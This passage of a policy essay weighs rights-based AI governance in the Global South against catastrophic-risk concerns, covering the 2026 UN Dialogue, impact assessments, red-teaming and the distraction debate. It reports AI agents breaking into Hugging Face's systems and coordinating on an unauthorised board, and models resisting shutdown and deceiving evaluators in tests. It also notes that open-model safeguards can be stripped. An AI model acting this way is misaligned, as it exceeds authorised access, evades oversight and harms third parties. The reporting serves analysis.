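Governments discussed many of the same problems at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN General Assembly created the Dialogue as a forum where every state can discuss AI. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars, reports more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states.

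Southern delegates mainly asked for access to AI and for the means to build and govern it. The South Centre, an intergovernmental research body for developing countries, calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the South in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It warns of dependence on foreign systems, including ones that companies trained on a country's own data, and asks that the benefits be shared. Some governments also had trouble taking part. The *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), delivered at the preparatory talks in April for a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, requests travel support for delegates.

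The three legal scholars found that the coalition's statement in Geneva did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The statements by Türkiye and Japan did not mention them either. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law, so the division was not simply between North and South.

Uruguay's delegation asked for human rights in its own statement but left them out of the one it delivered for the G77 and China. A joint statement has to satisfy every member of a coalition that includes both democracies and harsh dictatorships, so the omission doesn't show that most members oppose human rights. But it does weaken any claim that "the Global South" as a whole wants to govern AI through rights. Most of the arguments for governing AI this way come from scholars and civil society groups. Some governments support it too, including members of the Freedom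 Online Coalition, an alliance of 41 states that called for AI governance anchored in human rights law, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI*.

The Dialogue produced no binding commitments. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, summarised the areas of agreement, which included building capacity as well as access, and closing gaps in computing power, data and skills. CADE lists the protection of human rights and children among the recurring themes. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues" that would link existing initiatives and develop shared safety baselines. Chatham House expects this to strengthen weaker countries' position but not to offset American and Chinese dominance.

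The delegates also did little about the dangers that worry most AI safety researchers. The legal scholars found that the statements contained very little about where states should deal with AI as a threat to peace and security. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027.

### Two civil society programmes

Three days before the Geneva meeting, two civil society networks, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, published a much more radical programme. *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) describes the current AI order as neocolonial and illegitimate. The networks say a few American and Chinese companies control over 90 percent of global AI data centre capacity, while Southern communities supply labour, minerals, land, energy and water. They want an end to this "extractivism", action against corporate impunity, fairer rules on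 data and public investment in computing power that the whole world can use.

They also want states to apply "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from environmental law. In climate negotiations, it means every country must act, but countries that contributed more to the problem and can afford more must do more. For AI, one simple version would have states pay for a public computing centre in proportion to the computing power they already have. Based on the UN panel's shares, a billion-dollar centre would cost the United States $750 million, China $150 million and all other countries together $100 million.

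A rule based on computing power would make China the second-largest payer. This is difficult for the South because China negotiates alongside the Group of 77 as a developing country, though the two networks name its companies among those that dominate AI. The analogy with climate change is also imperfect, because a country's computing power is a better measure of its ability to pay than of the harm it has done. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, but the harm from a data centre depends on whether it is running, for example, a medical tool or a surveillance system.

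MAP-AI's open letter, published on 2 October 2026, is more moderate. Its signatories want governments to build on existing human rights law and to write AI rules openly, with due process and independent oversight of those who enforce them. They ask leading AI companies to adopt the UN Guiding Principles or apply them more fully. They prefer several connected initiatives to a single treaty and a global regulator.

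The letter is easier to act on because it doesn't require redesigning the world economy first. It also protects people from both governments and companies by requiring AI rules to be well justified and narrow. But it does much less about the 75 percent, since a company could follow the Guiding Principles faithfully and still own most of the computers. Both programmes are needed, because a South-led AI industry could also mistreat its workers as badly as the outsourcing companies in Nairobi are accused of doing.

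### The African Commission and Brazil

The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which the African Commission monitors, could connect human rights and distributive justice. It gives rights to peoples as well as individuals, including a right to development that states must secure "individually or collectively". Most human rights treaties have no similar provision, and a right held by peoples fits the demand for a fair share of AI much better than an individual right does.

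In February 2021 the Commission adopted Resolution 473, which calls on African states to make AI compatible with the Charter, keep humans in control of it and adapt imported systems to African needs. The Commission also committed to a study that would lead to guidelines. Neither a resolution nor guidelines can bind a state. The Charter's obligations fall on African governments, so it gives the Commission no power over the American officials who suspended Fable 5 or the company that complied.

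The Commission has trouble enforcing the right to development even against African states. In a decision made public in 2010, it found that Kenya had violated this right, among others, by evicting the Endorois people from their land around Lake Bogoria. More than a decade later, Kenya had still not carried out most of the Commission's recommendations.

Brazil has tried to put rights into national law. Its Senate passed an AI bill, number 2338 of 2023, on 10 December 2024. The Chamber of Deputies set up a special committee in 2025 to examine the bill but did not vote on it that year. The Senate's text would ban some uses of AI and impose stricter duties on high-risk ones, including impact assessments. It would also give people affected by a high-risk system the protections Bismillah Bee needed. They could ask for an explanation, contest the decision and have a human review it.

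The bill combines the two vocabularies, using levels of risk to decide which systems need the most scrutiny and rights to decide what people can demand. Its passage through the Senate also shows how easily lawmakers can trade protections away. To win enough support, senators removed social media algorithms from the list of high-risk systems, although the petitioners in the Ethiopian case blame such an algorithm.

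### How an impact assessment works

A human rights impact assessment is the main tool that rights advocates offer in place of, or alongside, a test of the model. The Danish Institute for Human Rights, whose guidance many companies use, divides it into five phases. Suppose that a state loan fund plans to score applicants with AI:

1. **Planning and scoping.** The assessors describe the system, identify who is responsible for it and list the people it could affect and the rights at stake, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination.
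2. **Collecting data.** They try the score on 1,000 past borrowers who repaid their loans. It would have refused 30 of the 600 who had payslips (5 percent) and 160 of the 400 who traded informally (40 percent). In interviews, several women explain that their mobile-money account is in a husband's name, so the software cannot see their earnings.
3. **Analysing impacts.** The assessors rank the impacts by the UN's test of severity. A lost loan may close a market stall for good, so the refusals rank high.
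4. **Deciding what to do.** The fund agrees to accept records from savings groups, to have a loan officer review refusals and to give reasons. If this would not be enough, it should abandon the score.
5. **Reporting and checking.** The fund publishes the results and measures the gap again after six months.

The assessors should consult the affected people in every phase. Without the interviews, they would have found the gap but perhaps not the reason for it.

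A frontier model evaluation starts instead with a dangerous capability that a model might have. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had US and British government testers, private organisations and its own staff spend thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company's later framework for rating jailbreaks has four criteria, which contrast with the UN's test of severity.

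| | Impact assessment | Frontier evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | People whom a use could affect | A dangerous capability |
| Main evidence | Interviews, records and statistical audits | Tests and attempts to defeat safeguards |
| Severity | How grave the harm is, how many it reaches, whether anyone can repair it | How much ability an attacker gains, for how many tasks, how easily, and how hard the method is to find |
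| Usual response | Redesign, a route to complain, compensation, or abandoning the use | Stronger safeguards, restricted access or delay |
| Likely blind spot | Dangers that nobody consulted knows about | Harm from ordinary, permitted use |

Anthropic's criteria measure how much an attacker gains, while the UN's measure harm to the victim, so the two would sometimes give different results. For example, a jailbreak that helps someone make fake nude pictures of classmates may offer an attacker little that other tools don't already provide, but it can do lasting harm to a 14-year-old girl.

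Red-teaming and impact assessments cannot replace each other. A red team can test whether a model can break into a power grid, while interviews with market traders can show whose name is on a mobile-money account. An impact assessment is easier to do for a loan fund than for a general-purpose model with hundreds of millions of users, because the model's developer cannot foresee most of its uses. The developer could assess the most likely and most dangerous uses, and leave the loan fund to assess its own use of the model.

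The usual weakness of impact assessments is that the company pays for them, chooses the assessors and decides whether to follow their advice. They can also come too late, as when Meta published its assessment of Myanmar in November 2018, more than a year after the army's campaign began. Frontier evaluations have some of the same problems, but another team with access to the model can at least repeat a test.

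### Rules that nobody enforces

Segun and colleagues count data protection laws in 36 of Africa's 54 countries and cybercrime laws in 39, but they acknowledge that governments often fail to enforce the data protection laws. The UN panel finds the same problem worldwide: dozens of instruments are meant to build ethics and human rights into AI, but their effect in practice is rarely measured.

Most of the new proposals would add a forum, an institute or a set of guidelines, none of which could force a company to compensate anybody. Negotiating as a bloc is more promising, because a contract can be easier to enforce than a principle. African governments that buy AI together could insist on notice before a supplier suspends service, tests in local languages and a local court for disputes. A supplier would still have to obey an American export order, but the contract could require it to refund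 customers or help them move to another system.

### Sovereign over whom?

Arun's point that Southern elites can harm their own citizens applies to these proposals too. Segun and colleagues use "sovereignty" to mean Africa's control over its own technology, but the ministry that gains this control may also be the one that runs surveillance cameras. Zimbabwean activists fear that facial recognition cameras in Bulawayo will be used to watch them, and moving the servers to Harare would not reassure them. A company that stores its data locally may also find it harder to refuse an improper police request.

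An African government can be right that Washington has too much power over its hospitals' software and still abuse its own power. A useful test of each proposal is whether it gives citizens something they can use against the state, such as a right of appeal or an independent regulator. Public computing power for universities passes this test fairly easily, but a national data centre under the interior ministry probably doesn't.

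### The price of protection

Rules can also delay tools that people need. Abdillahi warns that requiring local offices and servers raises the cost of entering a market, which could slow the arrival of useful AI in health, farming and finance. The cost per person is highest in small markets. If an impact assessment costs 60,000 dollars, it adds two cents per user for a product in a language with three million users, but ten dollars per user in a language with 6,000. A company might respond by not offering the product in the smaller language, so the people the rule was meant to protect would go without it.

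Governments can reduce this cost without giving up the protection. They could reserve full assessments for uses such as credit, welfare and medical advice, accept one assessment across several countries with similar conditions, or pay for assessments in small languages from public funds. An African safety institute could do some of the work once and share it. But if a ministry waives the assessment altogether, the harm from any mistakes falls on people like the traders whom the loan fund would have refused.

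## The objection that the rights framing neglects catastrophic risk

People who worry about catastrophic risk can accept all the evidence from Telangana, Nairobi and Bahir Dar and still think governments would make a grave mistake by putting rights first. An impact assessment can find the market traders whom a lending score would refuse, because their repayment records already exist, but it is much less useful against a disaster that has never happened. Some critics who hold this view come from the Global South and argue that poorer countries would suffer most from the mistake.

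### Harm that nobody could put right

Rights institutions mostly learn from failure, but efforts to prevent a global catastrophe would have to work the first time. After four months, Jharkhand suspended its policy of cutting grain deliveries, and India's Supreme Court told Telangana to recheck the ration cards it had cancelled. Families went without food in the meantime, but the state could still change its rules and a court could still order it to. After human extinction, nobody would be left to bring a claim, hear it or pay compensation. An engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people might leave the courts standing, but no compensation fund could make up for the deaths.

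Courts also usually require a claimant with an identifiable injury. Suppose releasing an AI model creates a one in 10,000 chance of killing everybody. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 800,000 lives. Yet nobody can name a victim beforehand, because each person's risk is only 0.01 percent. Nobody could sue over a death afterward either, because the release would have killed either no one or everyone.

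The scientific panel of the United Nations describes a similar problem for officials, an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act but may be too late by the time they have it. The usual answer is that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be for people to safely ignore it. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday, takes its title from this answer.

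Work on present harms can also displace preparation for catastrophes. If a ministry assigns all ten of its AI specialists to welfare complaints, none is left to plan for an AI-assisted attack on the power grid. Documented harms have complainants, lawyers and newspapers behind them, so they may get more attention than a less visible danger that is worse.

The poorest countries would have the least protection in an AI catastrophe. The UN panel considers the Global South disproportionately vulnerable to AI misuse because it has less capacity to limit the damage. Anyone who objects to an unfair distribution of harm therefore has a reason to care about catastrophes.

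The objection is strong against advocates who would address documented violations first, but weaker against the MAP-AI letter, whose signatories want human rights law to govern every kind of AI danger. Human rights due diligence is supposed to prevent harm, and extinction would rank first on all three parts of the UN's severity test. But because the test leaves out probability, it gives a government little help in deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe that might have a one in a hundred or a one in a million chance of happening. A separate question is whether the legal duty to protect life already requires states to act.

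### Six dangers for poorer countries

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, give the fullest Southern version of the objection. Three of the five authors have ties to the ILINA Program, an African research group on AI safety. By "highly capable AI" they mean systems that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people, which they expected within five to ten years. They describe six ways in which such systems could hurt the Global South:

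1. Poor countries could lose their main economic advantage, which is cheap labour. Companies that moved IT services and telephone sales abroad could bring the work home and automate it, and better robots could later do the same to manufacturing.
2. Wars could become deadlier. Africa, Asia and the Middle East have the most armed conflicts, and autonomous weapons would let small groups carry out large attacks.
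3. Dictators could become harder to remove. AI agents could watch dissidents around the clock, and armed machines would be less likely than soldiers to disobey an order out of conscience.
4. AI could manipulate people, especially where they trust it most. One international study found more trust in AI in Brazil, China, India and South Africa than in richer countries.
5. Western assumptions built into AI could push local cultures further aside once governments and businesses everywhere rely on the same systems.
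6. A system whose goals conflict with human wellbeing could cause mass death, up to human extinction.

Most advocates of the rights framing would recognise the first five dangers as harms to rights or to fair distribution. Only the sixth is the loss of control that worries AI safety researchers. Abungu and his co-authors differ from other rights advocates mainly on timing, because they want governments to act before the systems exist and so before anyone can document a violation. They also describe the sixth danger in terms of justice. They write that mass deaths are bad anywhere, but "particularly unjust" in Southern countries if the technology came from the North and mainly benefited people there.

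The evidence for the six arguments is uneven. The argument about repression is the best supported, since many Southern governments already use AI for surveillance and their courts and data protection authorities are often weak. On war, sceptics reply that armed groups in poor countries lack the expertise and computing power to use advanced systems. Abungu and colleagues answer that foreign powers already supply drones to the warring sides in Sudan, and that prices fall. The argument about manipulation rests partly on a guess. Studies have linked less schooling to belief in false scientific claims, and Abungu and colleagues suppose that the same is largely true of manipulation by AI. The predicted job losses had not yet appeared in Kenya's official figures in 2025, when the government reported that outsourcing was still growing.

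The paper also attributes the lack of preparation for catastrophic risk to poverty, armed conflict and weak institutions. These problems already take up most of the attention and money of Southern governments, so AI of any kind is a low priority. Even if these governments ignored every human rights complaint, they would still have little time for catastrophic risk.

Abungu and his co-authors recommend expert groups dedicated to studying highly capable AI, national policies that address it, and coalitions to pressure AI companies and Western governments. They doubt national rules would be enough, because people can use a virtual private network to reach a blocked service and the data centres may be abroad.

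### What influence these countries have

A finance minister in Lusaka might reasonably ask what Zambia could do about a model trained in California. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, argue that some Southern countries could matter a good deal, and name India, Singapore and Brazil. They identify four routes:

- Developers might train dangerous models in data centres on these countries' territory, which would put the training under local law.
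- Developers depend on people who rate a model's answers, so that training can steer it towards answers that people prefer. Many of these workers live in the South.
- Local developers could take a powerful open model and train it further into something more dangerous, and their governments could regulate this.
- Southern countries have often influenced international rules, including those on climate change and on patents for medicines.

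The first two routes look weaker in 2026. Very little of the computing power in the largest AI clusters is outside the United States and China. The UN panel also reports that developers are turning to synthetic data and automated feedback because good human labels are becoming scarce. Even where companies still need workers, one country acting alone has little leverage. Meta, for example, moved its content moderation from Kenya to Ghana.

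The third route is real, because anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model without the developer seeing it happen. Diplomacy is the most promising of the four routes, but it could also work against safety. In climate negotiations, some Southern governments argued that moving away from fossil fuels would hold back their growth. The 2023 paper considers what would happen if they came to see highly capable AI as essential to development, as they did fossil fuels. Southern delegates in Geneva in July 2026 mostly asked for access to AI. That request is reasonable, but it could become an argument against limits.

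Singapore is the best example of a small country with influence, since it led the multilingual safety tests in which Kenya took part. But it is one of the richest countries in the world, and the 2024 paper excludes it, along with China, from the Global South. Its record is therefore a poor guide to what Zambia could do.

### Problems with the same causes

In May 2023 more than 100 professors of AI, along with company executives and others, signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Many critics said it distracted from harm AI was already doing. Brauner and Chan (2023), who had helped to draft the statement and collect signatures, replied in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that the two kinds of harm share causes.

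One cause is that nobody knows how to build AI systems that reliably do what their designers intend. For example, a health system in the United States wanted to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but its software measured need by past spending. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, the software underestimated how ill they were. A far more capable system with a slightly wrong goal could do far more damage. The other cause is competition without much accountability. It led Microsoft to rush out a chatbot that threatened users, and it could lead companies to hand over important decisions to systems they do not understand.

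Brauner and Chan propose four remedies for both problems: public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and more money for research on safety and social effects.

Their argument fits Facebook's feed well, because the company gave the feed a goal that only roughly matched what people valued. It fits Bismillah Bee's case less well, because officials turned her away even after admitting the software's mistake.

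The remedies overlap only in part. Independent auditors could look for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities, although each task requires different skills. Governments might notice someone training a dangerous model if they monitored very large uses of computing power, but this monitoring would miss systems as simple as the ones in Telangana and Jharkhand. Brauner and Chan accept that the two kinds of work sometimes differ.

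### The charge of distraction

Many rights advocates make the opposite complaint, that talk of extinction takes attention away from people AI is hurting now. In *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance*, the digital rights group Access Now complains that regulators are wasting their energy on "science fiction risks that will never materialize" while ignoring surveillance and online violence against women. It blames the influence of organisations close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time.

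Five bioethicists, including Jecker and Atuire, make a more careful case in *Beyond the robot apocalypse*. They argue that biased algorithms and lost privacy look trivial beside the end of humanity, so people stop worrying about them. Besides AI safety, they want "AI justice", a transition to AI that treats disadvantaged groups fairly. But their journal article, *AI and the falling sky* (2024), does not dismiss existential risk. It calls for a wider view that also counts catastrophes unrelated to AI and AI's possible benefits. If AI could help prevent a pandemic, for instance, delaying it would also lead to deaths.

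In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue from the limited attention of governments, which can pass only so many laws a year. Governments already spend little on guarding against large asteroids, which could also wipe out humanity, because a strike is so unlikely. Richards and his co-authors think extinction by a rogue AI is unlikely too, because AI depends on people for its electricity and chips, and a fully automated economy would take so long to build that people would have many chances to stop. One co-author is a vice president at Google, which has a commercial interest in avoiding strict regulation.

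The premise about limited attention is plausible, but if talk of extinction takes up time that officials could spend on welfare errors, the reverse is also true. Which problem officials should put first depends on how likely and how bad each outcome is, and on what governments can do about it.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, object to how some people weigh extinction risk against present harms. Their organisation, AlgorithmWatch, takes long-term risks seriously but rejects longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. If someone multiplies even a 1 percent chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live, the result outweighs any harm to people alive today. The 1 percent is itself only a judgement collected from experts, unlike the odds of a coin toss, which anyone can check by tossing the coin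 many times. A right is also supposed to hold however large the expected benefit of violating it.

This is a good objection to calculations that depend on trillions of future people, but the case for preventing catastrophe does not need to count those people. A 1 percent chance of killing everyone now alive is an expected loss of 80 million lives. If the chance is one in a million, the expected loss is 8,000. The size of the loss therefore depends on a probability that nobody can measure. The value of spending on prevention also depends on how much it reduces the risk. A programme that lowered the risk from 1 percent to 0.99 percent would save 800,000 expected lives, but a programme might also fail to lower it at all.

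### Does talk of extinction distract anyone?

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the charge of distraction into four claims about what talk of existential risk does:

- it increases hype and investment
- it lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation
- it lets companies keep the discussion on the future
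- it leads politicians to write laws for systems that do not exist yet.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each supposed effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. For example, investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in a year, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply. In California, the governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. They conclude that the charge of distraction is largely unsupported, though they allow that some distraction may occur. They use fairly few examples, mostly American, and one member of the team works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

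Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge on individuals in three online experiments in 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions, all on one topic: existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how large their impact would be.

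The existential headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If worry about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms, the same headlines should have lowered their concern about those harms. The table shows how that concern differed from the control group's, with adjusted p-values in brackets. A low p-value, conventionally below 0.05, means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

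| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third and largest study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Only one of the six results supports the charge. In the second study, people who had read about extinction expected immediate harms to have less impact, but this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third study. In all groups, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

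Hoes and Gilardi's article is good evidence that a few headlines about existential risk do not make British and American readers forget about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of repeated coverage, and it provides no evidence about readers in Kenya or India. Hoes and Gilardi also concentrate on the effect of those headlines, so their article does not settle whether news about present harms makes people care less about extinction.

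### Money and political attention

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi surveyed the public, so their results also leave open whether talk of existential risk affects how funding, expertise and regulators' attention are divided.

Work on catastrophic risk has wealthy donors. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy has directed 336 million dollars to research on AI safety and alignment. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute received more than 600 million. But these sums do not show what the donors would otherwise have done with the money. Someone who gives to prevent extinction might have given nothing to a legal aid office in Hyderabad. To test properly whether work on catastrophic risk draws money away from rights work, researchers would need to follow the same donors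 and government departments over several years and see whether spending on rights fell as spending on catastrophic risk rose.

The evidence on public debate is mixed. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that journalists emphasized tangible social harms, such as economic damage and misinformation, more than researchers did, which counts against the idea that extinction has taken over the news. The *International AI Safety Report* did drop bias and privacy in 2026, but the UN panel took them up.

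### How speculative is the danger?

The charge of distraction depends largely on the premise that catastrophic risk is speculative, while harms to rights are real. El Louadi (2025), of the University of Tunis, gives a strong version of it in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. He argued that nobody had observed any of the three things a catastrophe would require: AI that keeps improving itself, AI with its own strategic awareness, and lethal misalignment that people cannot correct. He concluded that talk of extinction mainly serves to distract people from the growing power of a few companies.

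The paper's evidence was weak even in 2025. Its main graph shows smooth progress without sudden acceleration, but El Louadi calculated the line marked as observed instead of plotting measured results. He used a known formula to predict the models' performance from the growth in computing power, so the line was bound to be smooth. Another graph shows that yearly gains on a popular test fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, although spending rose, but gains on any test shrink as scores approach the maximum. The UN panel reproduces an index that combines about 40 tests, and on that index the best models improved by 15.3 points a year after April 2024, compared with 8.1 before.

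The panel reported in July 2026 that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at producing misleading results when they detect that they are being tested.

That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing caused a serious incident outside the laboratory by breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied what the agents had done. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), roughly 700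 agents took part in the attack over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. The agents were trying to get past a common test of hacking ability.

The three researchers spent only six days in total at OpenAI, and the company could redact what they published. Wijk and colleagues say, however, that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise.

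Nobody died in the break-in, and trying to beat a test falls far short of trying to disempower humanity. But hundreds of agents worked together for days on something their operators had not sanctioned, which does not fit El Louadi's picture of AI whose faults are ordinary statistical errors and too much deference to its users. The break-in also weakens the argument that people will have plenty of chances to stop a dangerous system, because they can use those chances only if they notice them in time.

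Anthropic's assessment of its own models was somewhat more reassuring. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged that the models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of autonomous actions that would contribute to a catastrophe. This judgement covered only models deployed by summer 2025, so it provides little evidence about the more capable ones released since. Anthropic published a much longer risk report in August 2026. Its three main subjects, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, are misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

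Part of the danger is no longer speculative, because people have observed AI systems resisting shutdown in tests, deceiving evaluators and attacking another company's computers without authorisation. The claim that such behaviour could lead to the end of humanity is still a prediction. Many researchers think that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to stay switched on and gather resources, and so would tend to seek power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* challenges recent versions of this argument and argues that it needs stronger support, given how much policy now depends on it. That is reasonable, but Access Now's confidence that the risks "will never materialize" is much harder to defend.

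The break-in also suits a rights analysis better than most catastrophic scenarios, because it had an identifiable victim and a company had decided to run the test. As Domino and Weedon complained, calling the agent "rogue" can hide the role of the people who designed the exercise.

### Small harms that add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh offers a way to connect the two debates by distinguishing decisive from accumulative existential risk. A decisive catastrophe is a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations, gradually weaken a society until it cannot survive a shock it would once have withstood.

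Loi and his co-authors describe a similar path to collapse, in which human rights violations damage democracy, weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and states that do not cooperate cannot deal with threats to everyone's survival. They consider this about as plausible as collapse caused by misaligned AI, and complain that longtermists give it far less attention because it is harder to model. They also say researchers would need to investigate whether this bias exists.

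An argument that relies on a long chain of events is hard to establish because every step has to happen. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the three steps after the rights violations has a one in five chance of following from the one before. The chance of all three happening is then 0.8 percent, which is far from negligible for a catastrophe. Nobody has good figures for the real steps, or for the several uncertain steps on which many arguments about misaligned AI depend.

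The idea that injustices can accumulate into a collapse gives people who fear catastrophe a reason to care about courts, elections and a free press, but it does less to help them choose between projects. If every injustice might contribute to collapse, a new appeals office in Telangana and a law against election deepfakes both count as preventing catastrophe, and someone still has to decide which to fund. Supporters of the appeals office do not need to claim that it helps humanity survive, because it would be worth having even if it did not.

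Gwagwa and Mollema take a different middle position, accepting that existential risks deserve some attention but questioning why anyone should rank them first. In their view, wealthy groups in the North can end up "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". They also think a focus on immediate harms does not capture the South's situation, because it can miss the slower loss of people's own concepts and options.

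### Who bears the risk, and who gains

Distributive justice covers risks as well as benefits, so it allows people to object to a risk before it causes harm. Suppose a new AI model would raise one person's annual income from 40,000 to 41,000 dollars in its home country, and another's from 400 to 410 dollars in Malawi. Both would face the same one in 10,000 chance of death, but the Malawian would receive a hundredth of the money. Even if the value of income rises only with its square root, the richer person would still gain about ten times as much. Nobody asked either of them to accept the risk, although the richer person can at least vote for the government that regulates the company.

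People can make this claim about fairness now, even without an identifiable victim. But if the model led to a cheap malaria vaccine, the Malawian might gain far more than the American and might reasonably want the developer to hurry.

Rules for open models are a harder case because the two agendas can conflict. Limits on releasing model weights would make it harder for criminals and armed groups to remove the safeguards from a dangerous system. But a ministry that runs a downloaded model on its own machines does not have to fear that the US government will cut off its access, and Richards and colleagues warn that such limits could also reduce transparency and strengthen monopolies. Governments could restrict only the models with the most dangerous capabilities, but they would have to test every model to identify them, and the countries that most need open models have the fewest people who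 can do the testing.

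## Whether human rights law already covers catastrophic risk

Advocates of the rights framing would have a good answer to the charge of neglecting catastrophe if human rights law already required governments to prevent one. Three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong argue that it does. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, conclude that states must regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Their argument has four steps:

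1. Every state must respect the right to life. The right appears in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and in regional treaties, and it also belongs to customary international law, which binds states whatever treaties they have joined.
2. The right includes a duty to protect people from foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies.
3. Under the precautionary principle, a state may not wait for scientific certainty when the possible damage is serious or irreversible.
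4. AI might cause extinction, and scientists disagree about whether the threat is real. States must therefore act before the disagreement ends.

The argument needs the duty to protect because private companies, which the ban on arbitrary killing does not bind, build most frontier models.

Druzin and colleagues draw the content of this duty from European Court of Human Rights rulings on dangerous activities, such as running waste sites and reservoirs. The court expects governments to regulate the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of such activities. Applied to AI, this would mean continually assessing the risks, licensing developers, and prosecuting those responsible if a system killed people.

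That would be much milder than a ban, but Druzin and colleagues also argue that no AI product should reach the market until its developer fully understands its possible harms, including existential ones. Nobody fully understands any frontier model, so this rule would keep them all off the market. The rule relies on a reading of the precautionary principle that reverses the burden of proof, and they concede that this reading does not yet have enough international support.

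### What the Human Rights Committee wrote

The best authority for the duty to protect is the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018. The committee, a body of independent experts, monitors compliance with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Its general comments influence courts but do not bind states.

The committee wrote that states must protect life from "all reasonably foreseeable threats", including those from private entities, and that a state can violate the right even if nobody dies. This supports the second step of the argument almost word for word. But the committee limited the duty to reasonable measures that do not impose "disproportionate burdens" on states, so a government can do its duty and still fail to prevent a disaster.

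The passages on weapons fit some AI dangers closely. States must stop weapons of mass destruction from spreading, including to private groups, and guard against their accidental use. A government would have trouble reconciling this duty with letting a company release a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The committee also wants states to plan for "massive cyberattacks" that disrupt essential services, and opposes deploying autonomous weapons unless their use has been shown to comply with the right to life. These passages give the most direct support for regulating misuse, but Druzin and colleagues rely mostly on other passages.

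The committee did not discuss AI that escapes human control. It asked states to "pay due regard" to the precautionary approach, but only in a paragraph on the environment. Druzin and colleagues also cite the document for the phrase "real risk of irreparable harm", which does not appear in it. The committee has used that phrase mainly about deporting people to dangerous countries. The error matters little, because the wording about foreseeable threats is enough to support their argument.

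### Does precaution apply outside environmental law?

The standard statement of the precautionary principle comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration. Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Small island states had argued for the principle in climate talks a year earlier, when Vanuatu's ambassador said they could not wait for conclusive proof because "the proof, we fear, will kill us."

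Druzin and colleagues call precaution a general principle of international law that now covers any uncertain threat to human existence. They point to treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, trade rules on food safety, and European court rulings on medicines. But their footnotes contain good evidence against this claim. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general or customary rule. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that general international law restricted the principle to the environment.

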